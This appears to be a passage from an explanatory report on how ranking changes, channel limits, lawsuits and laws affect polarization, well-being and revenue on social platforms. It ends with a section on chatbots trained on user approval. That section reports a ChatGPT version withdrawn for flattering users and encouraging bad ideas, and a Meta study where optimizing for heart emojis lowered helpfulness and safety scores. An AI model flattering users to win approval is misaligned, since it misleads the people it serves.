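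A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension acted on posts that expressed at least four. These posts made up about 11% of what people saw before the change. Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* emphasizes that the extension didn't delete anything, so people could still find these posts by scrolling far enough.

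People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 4.1. People who saw more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using X, but this difference did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

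Stray and colleagues compare this 2.1 degrees with their own 1.5, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 also includes cooler feelings towards one's own party. If both experiments had used the same measure, the difference between their results would probably be larger.

The amount of exposure could explain much of that difference. Piccardi and colleagues chose people with political feeds and told them to use X in a browser every day. Participants kept it open for an average of 44 minutes a day, and the extension removed about 91% of the hostile posts they would otherwise have seen. This supports the idea that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would have had a larger effect if it had reached people's phones. But nobody has tested whether a strong effect after one week would last for months.

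The experiment also suggests that a calmer feed may lead people to use the platform less. The original preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), found no significant change in time spent, sessions, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, however, the published version reports that people with the calmer feed spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with what they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. Neither article gives the size of the drop.

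*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) tested an earlier version in the laboratory, which reduced hostility without reducing the time participants spent on the feed. But the feed was simulated, so participants had less opportunity to switch to another app.

### Whether X could do more good at no cost

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, daily time fell by about 22 seconds (7%) on Facebook and 12 seconds (11%) on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds (11%) on X. The percentages are much larger than the seconds suggest because people spent little time on these sites in their desktop browsers. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has already found the best available trade-off between social benefit and profit. If X had, no ranking could both reduce polarization and increase use.

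One problem with this argument is that the headline time figures seem to describe only the two Perspective rankers, because they are almost identical to the separate results for those two. The statistical model matches people by date and by days since their feed changed, and it gives most of the control group the Perspective rankers' start date, so the three later rankers have few people to be compared with. The simple average across all five rankers is a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X, and *Diverse Approval* reduced time there by half a minute.

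The pattern could also be partly chance. Before the feeds changed, treated Facebook users were spending about 1.1 minutes a day more on the site than the control group, and treated X users about 0.9 minutes less. Unusually high or low use tends to drift back towards normal. That alone would make treated users' time fall on Facebook and rise on X compared with the control group, as happened, but it wouldn't explain the fall on Reddit.

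A few heavy users could have a similar effect. Average time on X was three minutes a day, with a standard deviation of about 20 minutes, so a handful of people changing their habits could shift a group's average for months. The large number of days narrows the team's margins of error, which may not fully account for this. Treating each person, rather than each day, as the unit of evidence would be a useful check.

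Even if the increase on X is real, some of it may have come from Facebook. The experiment changed all three feeds at once, and time on Facebook hardly fell among people who hadn't used X before the experiment, as we would expect if some X users had moved from Facebook to X. Across all three sites, the two Perspective rankers reduced total time by about 0.19 minutes a day, or 2%, which is not significant at the 5% level.

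Because the experiment changed all three feeds, it also can't show which one reduced polarization. The claim about X requires both benefits on X itself, but the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which changed only X, found less hostility and somewhat less use. Together, the two experiments suggest that a platform can reduce hostility a little with a small loss of use, though neither shows convincingly that it can do so without any loss.

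The Bluesky trial of a less toxic feed had more encouraging results for people's experience. The feed also promoted constructive posts, and Northwestern University reports that after the 2024 election, people using it enjoyed Bluesky more than people using an engagement-based feed. However, the researchers built the engagement-based feed themselves to imitate those on X and Facebook, and a commercial platform's version, refined over years, might be harder to beat.

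Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender that would let Bluesky users choose feeds of this kind. It could show whether people keep using a bridging feed when nobody is paying them to.

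## Limiting reshares, notifications, like counts and time of use

Bridging and demotion change which posts the optimizer ranks highly. A platform can also leave the ranking criteria unchanged and limit how the optimizer reaches people, such as by removing reshared posts, sending fewer notifications, hiding like counts or capping time in the app. Some of these limits clearly changed what people saw or did, but the tests that measured political attitudes or general well-being found no significant change in either. One campaign that asked people to go to sleep increased late-night use by almost 15%.

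### What a channel limit does

A channel limit leaves the ranking formula unchanged but removes some of the posts it can rank, or some of the opportunities to show them.

Suppose a user's four leading candidates are an angry article reshared by a friend (with a score of 0.12), a health guide reshared by another friend (0.11), a post from a group (0.10) and a friend's holiday photo (0.09). If a classifier detects the anger, demoting the article puts the health guide first. Removing all reshares needs no classifier, but it also removes the guide and puts the group post first. The optimizer still picks the most engaging remaining post, so attention may move to another channel without the content getting better.

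### Removing reshares

Reshares make up about a quarter of the posts people see on Facebook, according to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*. In a companion to their chronological-feed experiment, Guess and colleagues removed all reshares from some people's feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes these people as a random subset of 23,000 consenting users.

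*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Prithvi Iyer, 2023) reports that people with normal feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, while those without reshares spent 64% more. Removing reshares therefore reduced time on Facebook by about 5% (1.64 / 1.73), compared with 20% for chronological feeds. The people without reshares did not significantly increase their use of other social media.

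The share of the feed that came from friends fell by 10 percentage points, while the share from groups rose by 8 points and the share from pages by 2. Political news became less common, and people clicked on partisan news less often.

Accounts differ on how much untrustworthy news fell as a share of the feed. Iyer reports that it fell from 6.2% to 2.5%, or by about 60%, but R Street Institute quotes the original article's figure of "nearly a third". The quotation is the better evidence, and Iyer's figures may describe political news as a whole. If the number of posts people saw fell in line with their time on Facebook, they saw roughly 35% fewer untrustworthy posts in total.

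Removing reshares did not measurably change polarization, trust in the media or belief in the legitimacy of the election, but it left people knowing less about the news. Guess told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so reshares leave people better informed on balance. Iyer adds that this difference in knowledge appeared among the participants but not in estimates weighted to represent Facebook's users, so it may not apply to everyone.

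Limiting only long chains of reshares might block fewer reliable posts than removing every reshare. Participants at the 2024 workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that the negative relationship between quality and sharing was especially strong for posts that had been reshared many times in a chain. Such chains are rare, so the limit would leave most reshares in place, including a reliable article that a friend passes on directly. The 2020 experiment removed every reshare, so it cannot show how well a narrower limit would work.

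Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, took the 2020 experiments as evidence that the platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarization, according to *'It's not simple'* (Klepper, 2023). The results support a weaker conclusion, that taking a feature away from a few people for three months doesn't reverse polarization. Everyone else kept resharing, and publishers kept writing posts meant to be reshared. The researchers acknowledged that they could not assess the effects of the years before 2020.

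### Sending fewer notifications

In a test lasting more than a year, Facebook sent some users only relevant notifications. Their time on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than the comparison group's. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites this result from a 2022 post by Meta's analysts but doesn't give the size of either change.

A change in habits could produce such a reversal. Suppose someone gets 10 notifications a day and opens 10% of them, so they visit once a day. The platform then sends only the best four, and the person opens 20%, which makes 0.8 visits. If they gradually learn that notifications are usually worth opening, the rate might rise to 30%, or 1.2 visits. Fewer people may also turn notifications off.

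Sigerson and colleagues warn against expecting short-run effects to reverse elsewhere. At the workshop their paper records, experts from 15 platforms largely agreed that long-run effects usually have the same sign as short-run ones, and that the public literature exaggerates reversals because they are more interesting. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks matched the one after two months. Reversals are more common when a platform changes the quality or relevance of what it shows. The paper's public examples include Facebook's quality holdout and YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos, so the evidence for delayed gains comes from a few much-cited tests.

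More alerts can also raise use for a long time. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7%, and the gain later shrank to 2.5% but persisted. A platform that cuts alerts indiscriminately could therefore lose users permanently.

Choosing the right notifications to cut seems to avoid much of this loss. Instagram used to send the notifications that users were most likely to click on. But someone who opens the app every morning is likely to click and would have visited anyway. If one notification raises a person's chance of visiting from 95% to 96% and another raises someone else's from 30% to 45%, the second has a much larger effect on visits, even though the first gets more clicks. Meta (2022) reports that when Instagram began to select notifications by how much they would raise the chance of a visit, it sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement.

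None of these tests measured well-being. Some evidence suggests that notifications matter more to people who struggle to control their use of social media. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) found that people who reported problematic use received 27.4% more notifications than others and responded to a larger fraction of them. These people may have had more active friends, as the paper notes. In its complaint against Meta, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) quotes a 2019 internal presentation that described young Instagram users as "overload[ed]" by notifications. Randomly assigning some heavy users to receive fewer notifications would show whether notifications cause the problem.

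### Hiding like counts

Instagram also tested hiding like counts on other people's posts, in an effort known internally as Project Daisy. People could still see the counts on their own posts. The aim was to reduce negative social comparison, which means feeling worse about oneself after seeing how others are doing.

An internal study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If 30% of users had reported negative comparison before, a 2% relative fall would leave 29.4%. The small effect isn't surprising, because people could still compare themselves with others' photos of holidays, parties and bodies.

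The default almost entirely determined how many people the change reached. According to a 2021 Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. If hiding likes reduces negative comparison by the same 2% for everyone who does it, an opt-in setting lowers negative comparison across the platform by about 0.01%, and a default lowers it by 0.7%. People who seek out the setting may benefit more than average, but they would have to benefit about 50 times as much to make up the difference.

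By the same figures, about 65% of people turned the counts back on. Many users evidently wanted them, perhaps because a high count helps them find posts worth looking at. The proportion who would hide likes if everyone made a deliberate choice is probably between 0.72% and 35%.

Low use is a problem for any limit that people have to turn on themselves. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said only a few percent of their users adjust ranking controls, although one had increased use as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find or prompting people to use them.

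### Limiting time

Limits on time restrict every channel at once. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a $17.1 billion settlement with American states, subject to court approval. Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) lists new protections for users aged 13 to 18, including:

- a default limit of 120 minutes a day across Instagram and Facebook
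- no access from midnight to 6 a.m., no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and silenced notifications during school hours
- pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and after 60 and 90 minutes in total
- no like counts on teenagers' own posts

The announcement gives no measured effects. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts alleged in 2023 that teenagers averaged three to four hours a day on Instagram. For someone at that average, a firm two-hour limit would cut use by a third to a half, which is more than any ranking change has done. The effect will be smaller if teenagers can easily override the limit or move to other apps.

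Prompts that people can ignore have had much smaller effects in small trials, none of which focused on teenagers. In *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), people received notifications showing how long they had used their apps. Average phone use fell 6%, from 41.4 hours a week to 39.0. When the notifications stopped the following week, use rose to 42.4 hours. The trial compared the same people in different weeks, so ordinary variation could explain part of the change.

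Reminders may also work partly by being unpleasant. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) tested changes to Facebook on people's laptops. Goal reminders reduced daily time on the site, but some participants said they left sooner because the reminders annoyed or stressed them. Removing the news feed shortened visits, but some people said their total use hardly changed, and one had spent much of the time on messages.

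Turning off autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap, is a milder limit. An April 2017 email quoted in the Massachusetts complaint describes long-running tests in which videos either always or never played automatically. Autoplay increased total time for some people, including college and late high school students, and reduced it for others, so an average over all users could hide most of the effect on young users.

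### A sleep campaign that increased night use

Luo and colleagues studied a campaign in which one of China's largest short-video platforms asked users to limit their own time. In spring 2022, the platform recruited 28 celebrities to record friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. The platform wanted to reduce late-night use and show concern for users' health.

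Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users. It scored all other videos as usual. The bonus ended for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. The average user receives about 400 videos a day, so Luo and colleagues describe the campaign as changing at most one in 400 recommendations. The fraction was even smaller over the whole week, because each user could get only one boosted clip.

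About 18.5% of treated users and 2.3% of the comparison group received a clip. In the second column below, the whole difference in use is attributed to the additional 16% of users who received one.

| Change during the campaign week | All treated users | Users who received a clip because of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Total time in the app | +2.18% | +13.5% |
| Time between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.9% |
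| Time playing videos | +2.71% | +16.8% |
| Time watching live streams | Not significant | Not significant |

Total time stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for the next six weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. These results are unlikely to be due to chance. The margins of error seem to have been calculated as if each day of a person's use were independent, which would make them too small. But even if a person's days were perfectly correlated, the margin on the 2.18% figure would be only about one percentage point.

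Luo and colleagues argue that the clips gave the recommender new data about its users. It had been showing some people too few celebrity videos, and so had collected little evidence that they liked them. The bonus put a celebrity in front of these people, many of them responded, and the recommender began to show them more videos of related kinds. This is a known benefit of exploration, in which a system collects data by occasionally showing items it would not normally choose. The platform did this unintentionally, while trying to get people to stop watching.

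The content of the feeds fits this account. Categories that fans of celebrity videos also tended to watch, such as games, anime and sports, took up more of the feeds during the campaign and kept that space for the next eight weeks. Books, cars and news lost space. If users had only been reacting to the clips, the effect would probably have faded when the clips disappeared. Users who never opened the app at night, and so could not get the bonus, didn't change their behaviour.

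The size of the effect is harder to explain. Games rose from 3.9% of the average treated user's feed to about 4.1%, and celebrity entertainment's share hardly changed. Even if the whole change occurred among the people who saw a clip because of the bonus, games would have risen only to about 4.9% of their feeds. That increase seems too small to have nearly doubled their night use, although the recommender may also have chosen better videos within each category. The extra night use could also have caused some of the shift. If people prefer games and anime at 3 a.m., staying up later would change their feeds even if the recommender had learned nothing new.

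Whatever the exact cause, the platform sent its message through an algorithm that still ranked videos by predicted viewing and other engagement, so every response to the message became more data for the algorithm. An overnight block like the one in the Meta settlement avoids this problem because it shows people nothing to respond to.

### How much well-being a ranking change could restore

Experiments in which people stop using a platform give a rough idea of how much it affects their well-being. In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. The participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to court filings described by The Jakarta Post (2025). According to the filings, Meta then ended the research and internally called the findings tainted. The newspaper gives no effect sizes, and people who know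 they have given up Facebook may report feeling better partly because they expect to.

In the longer trials, leaving Facebook improved well-being by about 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. If ranking causes half of the harm that people escape by leaving, a ranking change that removed all of its share would improve well-being by about 0.03 to 0.045. That agrees with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people also found no difference in general well-being after the shift to comments and shares.

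Effects of this size are easy to miss. An experiment needs about 15.7 / *d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level.

| True effect (SD) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1,900 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

Changing a platform could still improve well-being more than leaving it does, because people who leave also lose what they valued. Suppose Facebook's harms lower someone's well-being by 0.20 standard deviations, and its benefits, such as news from friends, raise it by 0.12. Leaving would improve well-being by only 0.08, but a change that removed the harms and kept the benefits would improve it by 0.20. The harms and benefits can be hard to separate, though, as in the experiment that hid toxic posts and made people lonelier.

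Quitting a platform by yourself also differs from quitting along with everyone else. A teenager who gives up Instagram while friends stay may miss invitations and jokes, and might gain more if the whole class left. People may also replace one feed with another. In the 2020 election study, people given chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, according to Iyer. Trials in which individuals move between apps may therefore understate the effect of a limit on every platform.

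### How a small average can hide large effects

An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone feels slightly better, or that 5% of people improve by a full standard deviation, enough to transform many of their lives, while the other 95% don't change. Gains and losses can also cancel out. If a tenth of users improve by 0.3 standard deviations, another tenth get worse by the same amount and the rest don't change, the average effect is zero.

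Some people are likely to respond more strongly than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. The same ranking algorithm may also show that person far more of them. An experiment on all users would combine the results for people with eating disorders with those for millions of people who rarely see a diet video.

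Larger samples only partly solve this. A trial with 5,000 people in each arm can detect an average effect of about 0.056 standard deviations. If 5% of participants are vulnerable, each arm has only 250 of them, and the trial can detect an effect among them only if it is at least about 0.25 standard deviations. Researchers also have to know in advance which subgroup to examine, because searching through dozens will usually turn up a striking result by chance.

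A small effect can matter at the extremes even if it is the same for everyone. Suppose symptoms of depression are normally distributed and 10% of users are above some clinical threshold. Lowering everyone's symptoms by 0.05 standard deviations would reduce that share to just over 9%. On a platform with 100 million users, over 800,000 fewer people would be above the threshold.

None of this proves that large hidden effects exist. Several platforms at the workshop said that responses to ranking changes often differ greatly between countries, between age groups, and between frequent and occasional users. Others thought that most changes affect everyone by fairly similar proportions. Even then, the absolute effects would differ, since a 20% cut in harmful videos removes one a week for someone who sees five and 20 for someone who sees 100.

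Narrow goals are easier to test. One platform reported that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that raising general well-being was difficult. YouTube researchers described a recommender change meant to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than lower the average. A platform could likewise limit notifications or time first for the people who get the most notifications or stay up the latest, and measure well-being in that group.

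## What the changes did to revenue, and why many were softened or reversed

Few platforms have published what a ranking change did to their revenue. Facebook's advertising views rose when it switched ranking off in 2018. It also listed a revenue gain from the shift to comments and shares, but didn't give the size. Kalra estimated that showing random posts would cost TipTop 14% of its advertising income. For most other changes, the only public figures are for time or engagement, and revenue can't be calculated directly from either.

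### From time to revenue

A platform that lives on advertising earns:

revenue = users × minutes per user × posts per minute × ads per post × price per ad

A ranking change can move several of these terms at once, sometimes in opposite directions. The cases below are invented.

| Effect of the change | Minutes | Posts per minute | Price per ad | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duller feed, first weeks | −3% | +12% | −2% | +6% |
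| Duller feed, later | −10% | +15% | −5% | −2% |
| More absorbing feed | +5% | −12% | +2% | −6% |

People scroll faster through a dull feed, as they did on Facebook in 2018, and so see more ads, which can hide the damage for a while. In the third case, people like the feed better and stay longer, but they spend more time on each post and see fewer ads.

Experiments have found gaps this large. Showing users random posts on TipTop reduced the time they spent there more than twice as much as it reduced the number of posts they viewed. Hiding toxic posts on Facebook reduced the number of ads users saw three times as much as it reduced the time they spent.

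The effect on revenue also depends on which users spend less time on a platform. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) found that ads made up about 13% of the average American user's feed on Facebook, 11% on X and 9% on Reddit. Two-thirds of the variation in ad share on Facebook came from lasting differences between users. Age was the best predictor of a user's ad share, which the researchers think is because older users mind ads less and are worth more to advertisers. An hour of a teenager's time may therefore bring in less revenue today than an hour of a 60-year-old's.

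### How people respond to ads

The same study tested how much ads put people off. It recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, recorded their activity for six weeks, and then used a browser extension to hide 82% of the ads that some of them would have seen. Over the next six weeks, the users with hidden ads spent only 6% more time on Facebook and viewed 9% more posts and comments. The effect was no larger after 19 weeks. These users also did not ask for more money to give up Facebook for a month.

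A much longer experiment, in which Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users on a feed without ads for years, had a similar result. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) asked 53,083 people with and without ads how much money they would accept to stop using Facebook, and found no significant difference between the two groups. The 2024 version reported a median of $31.95 a month and ruled out a reduction of more than 10% due to ads. More than half of the researchers worked for Meta. The experiment's data on time spent imply that 10% more ads reduce use by about 0.9%.

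Because the response is so weak, a company can partly make up for lost use by showing more ads. Suppose a new penalty on hostile posts reduces the time people spend on Facebook by 5%. Facebook would need to show about 6% more ads per post to restore its ad views, which would raise the ad share of the average feed from 12.8% to about 13.5%. Revenue might still not recover fully, because if Facebook already shows close to the most profitable number of ads, extra ones will lower the price of each.

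A 10% cut in how often ads appear would have to raise use by about 11% to keep total ad views level. On Facebook it raises use by about 1%, even after years, so the cut would pay off only if advertisers offered much more for the remaining slots. Other services may differ, since a listener, for example, can't scroll past an audio ad. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite studies of search, streaming audio and online shopping that also found people used a service less when it showed more ads.

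The quality of the ads had a larger effect than the quantity. In a second part of the 2026 experiment, the extension replaced people's ads with ones that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Clicks on ads fell, and over 19 weeks time spent and posts viewed both fell by 13%. If a platform fills its ad slots with badly matched ads, people may later use it less. The result also suggests that a law against personalized posts should cost a company less if it still allows personalized ads.

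Subscriptions would end the direct link between viewing and income, but they look unattractive to platforms. People react far more strongly to prices than to ads. In the study's simulations, advertising earned about as much profit as subscriptions and gave users more value. The simulations hold the quality of posts constant, so they don't show whether a subscription platform would choose better posts.

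### What stronger ranking has earned

The revenue companies gained by strengthening their ranking algorithms also gives an estimate of what weakening them would cost. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* reports that Meta's sales rose 26% to $51 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and that managers credited AI with raising engagement and the revenue earned from it. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* adds that revenue from Reels had passed $50 billion a year as AI ranking lifted engagement. That is about a quarter of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

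If better ranking had produced all of that year's growth, undoing the improvement would cut sales by 21% (1 − 1/1.26). The real figure must be much lower, because Meta had also begun selling more ad space on Threads and WhatsApp, and its AI chooses and builds ads as well as ranking posts. The calculation gives a ceiling for one year's progress in ranking. It does little to measure the value of ranking as a whole, since switching to a chronological feed is a far bigger change than going back one year.

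Meta also had reasons to credit AI. It was telling investors that it would spend over $100 billion the following year, mostly on AI. Constantin notes that the company has presented extra time on Instagram as a success of its AI, while Instagram's Adam Mosseri now tells Australians that less time is a sign of a worse experience. Both statements may be accurate, but both benefit Meta.

### Why small losses stop a change

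At Meta's size, 0.1% of revenue is about $200 million a year. If costs stay the same, a fall in revenue also cuts profit by a larger percentage. At Meta's operating margin of 40% in late 2025, a 5% fall in revenue would cut operating profit by 12.5%.

Facebook approved only the weaker demotion of "bad for the world" posts, the one that did not reduce sessions. Short launch tests and team targets tied to use make such decisions likely, because the tests pick up a drop in sessions but end before a slow gain in retention appears. They also don't measure benefits to people outside the platform.

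Judging changes one at a time adds to the problem. Suppose staff propose 20 protections, each of which reduces use by 0.2%. Together they would reduce it by about 4%, which executives might accept for a much safer product. But nobody presents them together, and each is rejected because use fell in its own test. Changes that raise engagement benefit from being judged separately. Twenty of them could all pass even if each made the feed slightly worse, by too little for a survey to detect.

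Instagram similarly made hiding like counts optional, even though it knew that far more people would leave them hidden by default than would choose to hide them.

Revenue doesn't explain every retreat. Facebook's policy staff opposed one demotion because it would mostly affect right-wing publishers, and the company said it had always meant its 2020 election measures to be temporary. When Meta stopped demoting political posts in January 2025, it loosened its moderation rules at the same time, which suggests a wider change of policy.

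### Competitors ready to take the time

A company may lose some of its users' time to a rival if it weakens its feed and the rival doesn't. Suppose a teenager spends an hour a day on each of two apps. If the first app made its feed calmer, the teenager would spend 20 fewer minutes on it, and 12 of those minutes would go to the second app. The table shows the change in minutes for the first app.

| First app | Second app keeps its feed | Second app also makes its feed calmer |
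|---|---|---|
| Keeps its feed | 0 | +12 |
| Makes its feed calmer | −20 | −8 |

Whatever the second app does, the first loses 20 minutes a day by changing. If a rule makes both change, each loses only eight minutes compared with neither changing, and the teenager gets back 16 minutes a day instead of the eight from one app changing alone.

How much time users shift to other sites depends on what is changed. People spent more time on other sites when toxic posts were removed from their Facebook feeds, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found little sign of switching when they changed the ads.

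Some terms of Meta's August 2026 settlement with American states depend on what its competitors do. About $5 billion of the $17.1 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent limits and payments, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). If they accept, Meta would also tighten its daily time limit for teenagers and lengthen the overnight block. The block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. instead of midnight to 6 a.m., according to San Jose Inside's *Meta Agrees To Pay Nearly $17B in Settlement with States*. A new app could undo the arrangement if it had at least 5 million teenage users and kept them on it for 30 minutes a day over four months.

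Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said, "this framework will only work if all our peers join us". Platformer describes the company as playing a prisoner's dilemma with its rivals while presenting this as moral leadership. The 1998 American tobacco settlement addressed the same worry by reducing cigarette makers' payments if they lost sales to companies outside the deal (Gioino, 2026, *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’*). Meta instead pays more when its rivals join. It has still asked them to, perhaps because equal limits are worth more to it than the extra payment, or because the appeal is good publicity.

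### What the lawsuits changed

The settlement followed several defeats in court. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports. Meta appealed in July. In New Mexico, a jury set a $375 million penalty, and in August a judge added $567 million and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). That is about three hours a day, compared with the two-hour default in the settlement with the other states.

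Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge approved the settlement on 26 August, the day the states announced it. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It has argued throughout that nobody can prove its apps caused the harm, because teenagers use several platforms. Meta's lawyers had made changes to a report on teen safety. Mosseri, one of the few executives to testify before the trial stopped, denied that the changes were a cover-up.

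EPIC, a privacy group, says the states relied heavily on internal research showing that Meta understood the risks of its designs. But the deal ended the trial in its second week, before Mark Zuckerberg testified. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Holly Grosshans of the advocacy group Common Sense Media says she would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more about what Meta knew.

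The settlement covers some features that Meta had already studied, including like counts and autoplay. Meta must now prompt teenagers with an option to turn autoplay off. Teenagers can also choose a non-personalized chronological feed, and parents can make either setting the default. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that the feed option was a "major missed opportunity", because it covers only the home feed and few people change defaults.

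The payments alone give Meta a modest reason to change. Jackson puts the cost at about three months' profit. Gioino quotes a lawyer who says the payments are spread over ten years. On that schedule, paying the full amount would take about 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies with the terms, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects the audit reports to stay confidential. The largest planned test of limits on teenagers' feeds may therefore produce little public data.

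Other cases continue. A federal trial over claims by a school district in Tucson, Arizona, is scheduled for January 2027, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026).

### Laws that require an unranked feed

A legal duty changes a platform's incentives because every large competitor has to comply too. The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. That version doesn't have to be chronological, so a platform could comply by showing everyone the most popular posts.

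How much these laws cost platforms depends mostly on whether the unranked feed is the default. When people had to find the setting to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when like counts were hidden by default, 35% kept them hidden. The table combines those shares, which would apply if people treated an unranked feed the same way, with the 20% fall in time on Facebook in 2020 and the 50% fall in engagement that Mosseri gives as the upper end for Instagram.

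| How the platform offers the unranked feed | If use falls 20% | If use falls 50% |
|---|---|---|
| As a setting people must find | −0.1% overall | −0.4% overall |
| As a default people can change | −7% overall | −17.5% overall |

A company can comply with the first kind of law at almost no cost, and most users will notice nothing.

Australia has chosen something in between. Its Digital Duty of Care Act passed on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives. Under the government's plan, platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personal recommendations (Prime Minister of Australia, *My Feed, My Way*, 2026). Because every user will be notified of the choice, the share who leave the ranked feed should be well above 0.72%. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to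 let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred a feed without algorithmic recommendations unless users asked for them.

The penalties grew during the negotiations. The government first proposed a maximum of A$109 million (US$72 million), about three hours of Meta's 2025 revenue. The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, got this raised to 5% of a company's global revenue, or about US$10 billion for Meta. A company that made 2% of its revenue in Australia and lost half of that by complying would lose 1% of its revenue, a fifth of the maximum fine. Users can also take platforms to court (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*).

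Critics object more to the Act's wider duty to prevent harm than to the choice of feed. The American ambassador said the Act's vague definitions of harm and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that companies have a 12-month transition period, so there may be only a few months of data on a national change of feed before Australians vote.

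## Chatbots trained on user approval

Some AI companies train chatbots on users' reactions, much as platforms use reactions to rank posts. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had done well in user trials, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI has since reported that ChatGPT gives far fewer harmful responses to people in distress. No public controlled test seems to have measured how those changes affected people's use of ChatGPT.

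### How a chatbot comes to optimize approval

A chatbot starts as a language model trained to predict text. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers, and finally uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and each update makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves, much as the weights in a platform's value function shape its ranking.

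Some of these signals come from a reward model, a second model that predicts people's judgments. In the usual method, raters choose the better of two answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score *r* that fits their choices:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. Users can also give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a reward model can learn to predict that rating directly, as a platform predicts likes.

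Meta tried training its own chatbot on user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart emoji. They trained three versions of the chatbot with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on that prediction, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same. Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the 0.1 version than to the version that ignored hearts, and 28% more to the 0.3 version. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight rose, while safety scores fell by a similar amount at both nonzero weights.

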